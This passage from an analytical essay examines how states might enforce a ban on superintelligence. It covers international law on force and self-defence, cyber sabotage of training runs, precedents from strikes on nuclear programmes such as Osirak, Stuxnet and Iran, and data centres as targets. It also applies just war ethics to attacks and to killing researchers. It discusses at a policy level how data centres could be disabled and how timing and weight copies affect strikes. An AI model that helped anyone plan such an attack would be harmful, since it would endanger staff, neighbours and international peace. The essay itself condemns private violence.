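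MIRI also lists stronger obstacles that it left out of the drafts. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's data centres. New chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so that if a state left, the others would withhold approval and its chips would stop. This would solve the main problem with an embargo if the state could not bypass the approval requirement.

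States could also keep their most important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty. The great powers would be reluctant to put their military computers where another government could seize them. This arrangement would change very little for the many smaller countries whose companies already rent computing from data centres abroad.

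## Attacks on facilities: legality and results

Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty would let one state bomb another's data centre to prevent a superintelligence. The legality of the bombing would depend more on the UN Charter, which binds all 193 UN members, than on that treaty.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 contains one of the two exceptions, which allows a state to defend itself, or another state that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report to the Security Council immediately, and may continue only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

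Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to peace. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on the law of cyberwar, points out that a threat to peace is a lower threshold than the one for self-defence, because no attack needs to have happened yet.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. Lawyers who believe it can act first usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set the boat on fire and let it drift towards the falls. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no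 choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Many governments have since accepted Webster's words as the test for pre-emptive force, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. Preventive force, which is used against a danger that may arise later, fails the test. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general similarly accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant one should take its evidence to the Security Council.

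A state can also respond to a broken treaty with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Under rules the International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to make the violator comply, and may not involve force. States often accuse one another of breaking treaties, and without the ban on force, a state could lawfully bomb another over a dispute about fishing rights.

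### A secret training run in three situations

Suppose a state has secretly begun a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and another state wants to bomb the data centre.

If the violator had joined MIRI's treaty, the attacker would say that the violator had consented to Protective Actions. States can consent to foreign force on their territory, as Iraq did in 2014 when it asked the United States to bomb Islamic State. But Iraq was asking for help at the time, whereas a member of MIRI's treaty would be agreeing, perhaps years in advance, to an attack on itself that it would oppose when it happened.

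The precedents for advance consent are discouraging. In 1960 Cyprus signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Cyprus denied that the treaty allowed force, the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, and Turkish troops are still there. The African Union's founding treaty is more explicit and lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. In December 2015 the union approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, but it dropped the plan after Burundi's government said it would treat the troops as invaders.

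The target might also say that it had withdrawn its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. MIRI's 12-month notice period is meant to prevent sudden exits, but it is unclear whether a state can give up its right to refuse an attack.

If the consent was invalid, the rest of the treaty could not make the attack legal. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other agreement. Members of MIRI's treaty would promise not to regard a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise cannot override Article 2(4). Most lawyers also think the ban on aggression is one of the few rules that states cannot contract out of, and a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. The attacker would therefore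 have to argue that using force with real consent does not breach the Charter at all. That argument is respectable but untested in a case like this.

The attacker's legal position is much weaker if the target state never joined the treaty. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Such a state would not breach the treaty by training a superintelligence, so other states could not cite a breach to justify countermeasures. They could still legally refuse to sell it chips, unless they had agreed to sell them.

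Both MIRI texts allow Protective Actions against non-parties, including states that have withdrawn. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006, three years after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, imposed those sanctions, and they did not authorise force.

Security Council approval would make the attack lawful whether or not the target state had joined the ban. In 1990 the Council authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In 1992 it declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, and it could make the same finding about superintelligence. It could also impose the ban on all states, as it obliged them in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. However, each of the five permanent members could veto an attack on itself or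 an ally. The Council is therefore likely to authorise force only against a smaller state that none of the five wants to protect.

Article 2(4) also covers threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that it is illegal to threaten force that would be illegal to use. MIRI's standing threat to non-parties would therefore be no more lawful than the attacks themselves, and the same is true of the threat of strikes on data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues would use as a deterrent. In practice, governments often make such threats without legal consequences.

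### MIRI's appeal to self-defence

The drafters' answer to most of these difficulties is that an attack on a superintelligence project would be self-defence. Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat "may require pre-emptive actions". If this is correct, the legality of an attack does not depend on consent or membership.

The best legal argument for attacking a facility before it causes harm is that the usual reason for waiting doesn't apply. A state that is attacked first can normally still respond, but nobody could respond to a superintelligence that had killed everyone. Some governments already interpret "imminent" broadly. In 2017 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, endorsed a list of factors that includes the likely scale of an attack and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Under those factors, the threat might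 count as imminent in the final weeks of a training run, even if nobody knew when the harm would begin. Courts also interpret a treaty partly by how its members later apply it. If 150 governments declared that building a superintelligence was equivalent to an armed attack, a court would have to take the declaration seriously.

The best argument against the self-defence claim is that training a neural network is not an attack. The developers would probably want to cure diseases, make money or strengthen their country, and if their system killed people, it would be an accident from their point of view. The law of self-defence has never covered dangerous accidents. After the Chernobyl explosion spread fallout across Europe in 1986, no government claimed a right to bomb the Soviet Union's other reactors of the same design.

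Supporters might reply that the law sometimes excuses drastic action against accidents under necessity, a separate defence for a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission does not allow necessity to excuse aggression, however. One example it gives of necessity is from 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which sailed under the Liberian flag, ran aground outside British waters and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. No state protested, but the owners had abandoned the ship, and it was not on any state's territory.

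Timing also makes Webster's test hard to meet. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take months even on 100,000 H100s, so a government that discovered it early would have plenty of time to deliberate. An attack in the last few days might meet the test, but only if the government knew that this particular run would produce a superintelligence, which even the developer is unlikely to know. An attack on a run just above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fail the test, since companies have trained larger models for years.

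Under present law, the objection seems stronger. A court that accepted MIRI's argument would find it hard to reject the same argument from any state that sincerely feared a rival's technology. Article XII also lets the attacker delay its public statement until security permits, whereas Article 51 requires an immediate report to the Security Council. In 1986 the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The drafters could fix this by requiring a confidential report to the Council at the time of the attack.

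### Cyber sabotage

Many people who would consider sabotaging a rival's AI project would prefer to use software. Governments broadly agree that a cyberattack can count as a use of force, and several have published their views on when it does.

| Government | When a cyberattack counts as force |
|---|---|
| United States (2012) | If it directly causes death, injury or significant destruction |
| France (2019) | Possibly without physical damage, depending on factors such as the target and the intended effects |
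| Netherlands (2019) | Possibly if it causes very serious financial or economic damage |
| Britain (2021) | If its effects are similar to those of a conventional attack |

China has been less specific. It emphasises respect for sovereignty online, and in 2017 it was reportedly among the governments that resisted a UN statement about self-defence in cyberspace.

Disabling a data centre's cooling until thousands of chips burned out would probably count as force under all four positions. Corrupting the weights during training is harder to classify because it does no physical damage. Renting 100,000 H100s for eight months at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 billion, so ruining a run of that size might count as force for the Dutch government but probably not for the American one.

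Stealing files or reading messages is espionage, which international law does not clearly forbid. France considers any unauthorised intrusion into its systems a possible violation of its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that a separate rule against such violations exists, so the two governments might disagree about whether the same hack is legal.

Sabotage that falls short of force could be a lawful countermeasure against a state that had joined the ban and broken it. The saboteur should normally ask the violator to stop first, and choose reversible effects where possible. Corrupting a model's weights is reversible if the developer has an earlier copy, but although this makes the sabotage easier to defend in court, it also makes it much less useful. France holds that only the injured state may take countermeasures, while Estonia holds that other states may help. This disagreement might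 not matter much under a superintelligence ban, since every member could claim to be in danger.

### Osirak

Both MIRI texts cite past attacks on weapons programmes as precedents for Protective Actions. The most famous attack, which they leave out, is Israel's raid on Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) says that Israeli agents had already sabotaged the reactor's cores, damaging them with explosives at a French plant in 1979. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

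Israel claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Even the United States voted for the resolution, though the Council imposed no sanctions. Israel's claim was harder to accept because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reactor was under international inspection.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collected estimates that differ enormously. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq might not have been able to build one.

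| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 10 to 30 years for one warhead |

Iraq would also have had to deceive the inspectors and the French technicians who worked at the reactor every day. Reiter calculates that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, and France controlled the supply. But critics, including the former inspector Roger Richter, argued that Iraq could have worked between inspections, which happened at most every two weeks, or invented excuses to keep inspectors away, as it did for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980.

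The strongest evidence against the raid is its effect on Iraq's weapons programme. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret programme that had not existed before. Reiter dates the programme earlier, reporting that Saddam Hussein had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But both think the raid made Saddam more determined. Khidhir Hamza, one of the scientists, later said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. His accounts have varied over the years, so the figures may be exaggerated.

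The new programme had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult than making plutonium in a reactor. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed that the raid delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued more cautiously that it delayed Iraq just long enough for the 1991 Gulf War to intervene. That may be right, but Israel could not have planned on Saddam Hussein invading Kuwait.

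### Iraq in the 1990s

The Security Council authorized the Gulf War, so the war's air raids on Iraqi nuclear sites had a much better legal basis than the Osirak raid, but they were less impressive militarily. Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that some facilities survived because the United States did not know about them. According to a study the US Air Force commissioned, the planners began with two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later found more than 20.

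Inspectors did most of the disarming of Iraq. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to let them search for banned weapons and destroy what they found. Iraq lied to them and obstructed their work, but over several years they dismantled its nuclear facilities and removed its weapons-grade uranium. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had never made a concerted effort to restart it.

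The United States and its allies also bombed Iraq to punish it for obstruction. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. According to Fuhrmann, the strike significantly reduced Iraq's ability to enrich uranium by one method. The UN secretary-general had said that another allied raid, a few days earlier, was consistent with the Council's resolutions.

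*If Anyone Builds It* cites Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it is a poor one. The United States and Britain claimed authority from earlier Security Council resolutions, while Russia and China objected that the Council had not approved the bombing. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets seems to have been relevant to nuclear weapons. Weapons inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. During that time governments had little reliable information about Iraq's weapons, which contributed to the mistaken case for invading in 2003.

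### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together. It sped the centrifuges up, then slowed them almost to a stop, and hid the changes from the operators. By the time researchers discovered it in 2010, it had infected about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran.

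The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program vary more widely. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. In 2013 Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the effect was small at best, because Iran's output of enriched uranium continued to grow.

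No government admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, and Iran didn't go to war over it. States argued little in public about whether it was legal. A group of experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia later agreed that it was a use of force, but split over whether it was also an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force.

The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is probably the most encouraging precedent for people who want to sabotage a training run quietly. It killed nobody, and for months Iran did not know why its centrifuges were failing. But Iran repaired the damage, and the attack would have been harder to repeat once its engineers knew what to look for.

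### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That level is a short step from weapons grade, and the amount was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

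The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. The Group of Seven large democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and the other BRICS countries said the attacks violated international law. The Council had condemned the Osirak raid but did not condemn these attacks. This time, however, the United States, which holds a veto, was one of the attackers, so the lack of condemnation is weak evidence that the law has changed.

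In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a longer war. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence of an imminent threat and argues that the United States had not exhausted diplomacy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, that the United States had to act before an Israeli attack provoked Iran into retaliating against Americans. This is a peculiar legal argument, because it would let a state create its own right of self-defence by allowing an ally to strike first.

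*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) says that early intelligence reports and the head of the IAEA suggested the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while Trump said the programme had been obliterated. The Pentagon soon put the delay at up to two years. The estimates differ partly because analysts can see craters from space but, as CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* explains, can only speculate about damage underground.

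The Korea Times reports that by October 2026 all three of the Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025 had been destroyed or were thought to be out of action, and that Iran was not known to be enriching uranium. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* quotes Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, telling the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt at repairs. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security found in May that the strikes had also ruined facilities and killed people essential to making a weapon. More than a year without known enrichment suggests that the first estimate of a few months' delay was too low.

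However, nobody outside Iran knows where all the uranium is. Grossi thinks that slightly more than 200 kg is in tunnels at Isfahan, which would be enough for four bombs. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The IAEA also lost track of Iran's centrifuges after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal.

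The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that air power can delay a nuclear programme as large as Iran's but cannot eliminate it without troops on the ground. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft warns against mistaking "visible damage for verifiable constraint". Before the war, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared sites, and the stockpile was known. The attacks ruined the plants, but nobody can now check the stockpile. The attacks may turn out to have done more harm than good if Iran's leaders now want a bomb more than they did before.

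### What the studies found

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor. It found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

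These findings rest on very few cases. On the political science site Good Authority, the same researchers count only two peacetime strikes. To estimate a delay, they also have to guess how quickly the programme would have advanced without the attack, and such guesses can differ widely, as they do over Osirak. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so an attack on a randomly chosen programme would probably do worse.

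Kreps and Fuhrmann find that attacks worked best when the target state was still far from building a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law. By the time a threat is imminent enough to meet Webster's test, the state may have spread its work over many sites. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, while Iran had at least six that an attacker might need to destroy.

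The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with a few imported parts may give up because starting again is too expensive. A state that can already produce its own nuclear material has the skills to rebuild, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to want a deterrent. States in between could give up or rebuild. The hypothesis is plausible but has little data behind it, since the brief counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities.

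*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the target was highly autocratic. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

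Some leaders have been more cautious than this result suggests. Fuhrmann reports that fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, and that George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor partly because he expected "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor instead, and few governments complained.

If AI follows the pattern of attacks on nuclear facilities, legal rules alone would not prevent attacks on data centres. A government would probably attack a rival's project if it believed the project might destroy it and thought the attack could succeed. The record is least helpful about the most likely violators, which have nuclear weapons, because states have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed rivals but have hardly ever tried.

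### Data centres as targets

Data centres have been hit in war, though nobody is known to have bombed one to stop an AI from being trained. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as a source of national power, predicts that military planners will keep lists of data centres as they once kept lists of airfields and missile silos. It also mentions less violent methods, such as disrupting supplies or inflaming local opposition to the power and water projects that data centres need.

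A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than Iran's enrichment plants. It is usually above ground, gives off a lot of heat, contains no radioactive material and depends on transformers and cooling equipment that a small bomb could wreck. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection, partly because bombing one could contaminate a whole region. Data centres have only the ordinary protection of civilian buildings, which they lose if they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage.

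The chips would also be hard to replace. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but almost no country can make advanced AI chips. If an attack destroyed 100,000 H100s in a country under embargo, and smugglers could bring in 1,000 a month, rebuilding the cluster would take more than eight years. A state with its own chip industry would recover much sooner, so Braut-Hegghammer's distinction between beginners and advanced states probably applies to AI too.

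For a longer delay, an attacker could destroy the chip factories instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists attacks on chip supply chains among the most extreme steps states might take to hold back one another's AI. Since nearly everyone depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, bombing them would also cut off the chip supply of the attacker and its allies. A coalition that included Taiwan could get most of the benefit by refusing to sell chips to the target.

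The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that model weights can be copied. Iran can hide 200 kg of uranium in a tunnel, but it cannot duplicate it. Suppose a state is three-quarters of the way through a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP when bombs destroy its 100,000 chips, but it has another 20,000 hidden elsewhere. With a recent copy of the weights, it could finish the run on those chips in less than ten months at half speed. Without a copy, it would have to start again and would need more than three years. Bombing the data centre after the run has finished would destroy the chips, but the model might survive on a drive somewhere else.

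An attacker would therefore want to strike early, preferably before training began. But the target might then be a half-built warehouse, and it would be very difficult to convince anyone that this posed an imminent threat. MIRI's treaty helps a little with its own members, because an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is already a violation, but it doesn't help with a state that never joined.

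The people who designed the model would usually survive an attack on the data centre, because AI researchers rarely work there. Iraq's scientists survived the Osirak raid and went on to build a larger programme. AI researchers could do the same if they got more chips, and an attack might persuade their government to give them whatever they asked for.

The world's largest concentration of data centres is in northern Virginia, on the outskirts of Washington. Missiles aimed at a data centre there could easily hit homes, and the data centre itself may also serve hospitals, banks and emergency services. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but might also make leaders more willing to order one.

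Finally, the attacker would need to know when to stop. It could decide for itself that the danger has passed. Otherwise, under MIRI's texts, it would wait for inspectors' certification or a verified surrender of the chips, and both require the cooperation of a government that has just been bombed. Iran has refused to cooperate since June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked it again eight months later. A state that had bombed a data centre and could not account for the weights would face the same pressure to keep bombing.

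## The ethics of hunting those who continue

Two years before MIRI published its draft treaty, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that states should defend a ban by force. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building one. He wanted governments to fear a war less than a violation of the ban. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk from large training runs.

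The proposal is about law and how states should enforce it. Critics have wrongly described it as a call for terrorism or nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky rejects attacks on AI companies and the people who run them, and the airstrikes he proposes would use conventional weapons. The nuclear risk is that the target might retaliate. He had earlier imagined, in an off-the-cuff remark, a treaty that relied on nuclear weapons, but has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

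In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky applies the idea to North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, diplomats should tell its leaders that they were terrifying the United States and China, and that conventional weapons would destroy the site unless they shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its nuclear weapons, since its leaders probably know how that would end, but he would not spare the data centre out of fear of those weapons.

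He wants such threats to be blunt because wars have started when a leader misread a warning. One of his examples is Hitler, who invaded Poland in 1939 after Britain had promised to defend it. The example is weaker than it looks, because a leader can understand a threat without believing it, and Hitler's foreign minister had assured him that the British were bluffing.

### State force and private violence

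Yudkowsky wrote the later essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. The attack set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who had written about "our impending extinction", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that groups warning about AI condemned the violence. The suspect pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

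In the essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of force. Official force in a well-run state is predictable and avoidable. People who pay their taxes know they won't be arrested for tax evasion. A law against building superintelligence would work the same way, since anyone could avoid punishment by not building one. The second kind is private violence, which nobody can plan around because the attacker follows rules that only he knows. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the first kind, on the same terms as everyone else, and not to have to fear the second.

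He also argues that private violence would not stop AI development, and that only a rule that applied everywhere could. If the head of an AI company died or resigned, someone else would take over. If one company closed, others would hire its researchers and buy its chips.

This second argument is correct about the present race, but it would be weaker under a successful ban. If only one hidden laboratory were still developing advanced AI, harming its few experts might delay it considerably. The case against private violence therefore can't rest only on futility. Trying to burn down a house with people inside is wrong even if it might work. Under a ban, a person who discovered a secret laboratory could report it to the authorities instead.

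Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to bring down a government or expel an occupier, so they are only loosely comparable to a firebombing. Some readers of the essay replied that violent movements that win, such as the American revolutionaries, can rewrite their own reputations, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. A 2021 review of experiments, which are closer to the present case, found that reports of nonviolent protest made people somewhat more favourable to the protesters' cause, while reports of violent protest had no clear effect.

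The most serious reply is that states also act lawlessly. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was defending rules the king had broken, and that its official status mattered little. Governments also make exceptions for themselves and choose which offenders to prosecute. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying that laws can be unjust and that his description fits well-functioning states, which not all real states are.

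The objection means that a government cannot make an attack lawful in Yudkowsky's sense merely by ordering it, though it does not excuse private attackers, who have no published rules. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre for exceeding a limit that Washington had never announced, or was itself exceeding, the Chinese could not have predicted or avoided the attack. His argument supports strikes only under a published limit that also binds the attacker.

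### The just war tests

Just war theory sets a stricter standard. It began in Christian ethics, but secular philosophers and military lawyers now also use it. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) explains that Thomas Aquinas required a legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. Later thinkers developed the requirements of proportionality, a reasonable chance of success and last resort. Other rules protect civilians once fighting begins.

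A just cause is traditionally a grave wrong. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's reply in AI Frontiers to critics of their deterrence plan, claims that building a superintelligence could count as an act of war. But the builders would not mean to hurt anyone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has discussed a careful driver whose car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. People who built a superintelligence after most governments had warned them not to would be taking a far larger risk, and more knowingly.

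People who continue AI development under a ban might believe they are saving lives. A reader discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* online estimated that if only superintelligence can cure ageing, a 30-year ban would lead to 1.9 to 3.8 billion more deaths. Since both sides could sincerely claim to be defending humanity, a just cause has to rest on evidence outsiders can examine. That evidence would be much stronger against a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP than against a small country's run of 10²⁵ FLOP on medical data, though both would break MIRI's limit.

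The requirement of legitimate authority rules out private attackers. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, takes from Augustine the principle that nobody may leave war to "factions, companies, private militias, or mobs". Deciding which governments qualify is harder. Under MIRI's texts, a single member could judge its own case, at least until the council reviewed the attack. A coalition that included some of the attacker's rivals would have a better claim, because those rivals would have no reason to help the attacker gain an advantage.

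A right intention means attacking only to remove the danger. A simple test is whether the attacker has given up the same work. If a government bombed a competitor's cluster while enlarging its own, other states could fairly conclude that it wanted to win the race.

Last resort usually means that no milder measure has a reasonable chance of working in time. It cannot mean that a government must try everything, since further talks are always possible. Milder measures include reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. This might work if China feared American domination, but it would not help if China feared that the United States would lose control of its system.

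The requirement to spare civilians is probably the easiest for an attacker to meet. The philosopher Linderoth (2026), writing about the war in Iran, says that political philosophers are bound to reject preventive strikes on civilians. A strike on a data centre need not kill many people, because the attacker could telephone a warning that gives the staff time to leave, and nobody could move the machines in an hour. But copying a terabyte of weights onto a portable drive takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. A warning long enough to save the staff might therefore also save the model, a risk that an attacker who takes civilian lives seriously would sometimes have to accept.

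### Arrest, sanctions and asylum

Whether an attack is a last resort depends on what else a government could do to the people and the state responsible. The main options differ in who suffers and in how much the government can undo if it was wrong.

| Response | Who suffers most | If the suspicion was wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of asylum | Relatives who stay behind | Little harm done | Few may accept |
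| Arrest and trial | The suspect | A court can free the suspect | Police must reach the suspect |
| Chip embargo | Companies and researchers | States can lift it | Leaves existing chips running |
| Broad sanctions | The whole population | States can lift them, but not undo the harm | Slow |
| Airstrike | Staff and neighbours | Nobody can undo the deaths | Could start a war |

Arrest is the fairest response because it falls on the people responsible and gives them a chance to answer the charge. It fails mainly when their government protects them. States would then have to consider sanctions, which can be harsher than people often think. UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished millions of people who had no say over Saddam Hussein's weapons. It was also common to hear at the time that the sanctions had killed half a million children, but later research found that Hussein's government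 had manipulated the survey behind that figure. An embargo on AI chips seems much easier to justify, because few people would go hungry without them.

An offer of asylum is the kindest of these responses, provided the researcher can accept it safely. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and later appeared in the United States. American officials said he had defected, but he said they had abducted him. He returned in 2010 to Iran, where he had left his wife and young son, and the government hanged him in 2016. A government that encourages researchers to defect owes their families protection too, and should not press anyone to defect if it cannot get their relatives out.

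### Whether a researcher is ever a legitimate target

Some governments have killed weapons scientists instead. Israel appears to have killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attack, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. One of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had survived a car bomb in 2010. Earlier killings were mostly covert, but Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* notes that this time Israel took responsibility and gave its reasons.

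Lawyers disagree about whether these killings were legal. In wartime, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested in 2009 that an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people.
- It causes that harm directly, which the Committee takes to mean in a single step.
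- Its design is to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, is inclined to think the Israeli attacks were lawful, though he says he does not have enough facts. He took part in the expert meetings behind the Committee's guidance, where the experts agreed that an army may not attack munitions factory workers on their way to work. Some doubted, however, that nuclear weapons experts whose knowledge might decide a war should have the same protection. An article in IJL's *JUSTICE*, an Israeli legal magazine, relies on a similar idea, saying that the Iranian scientists had exceptional expertise and were working to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel.

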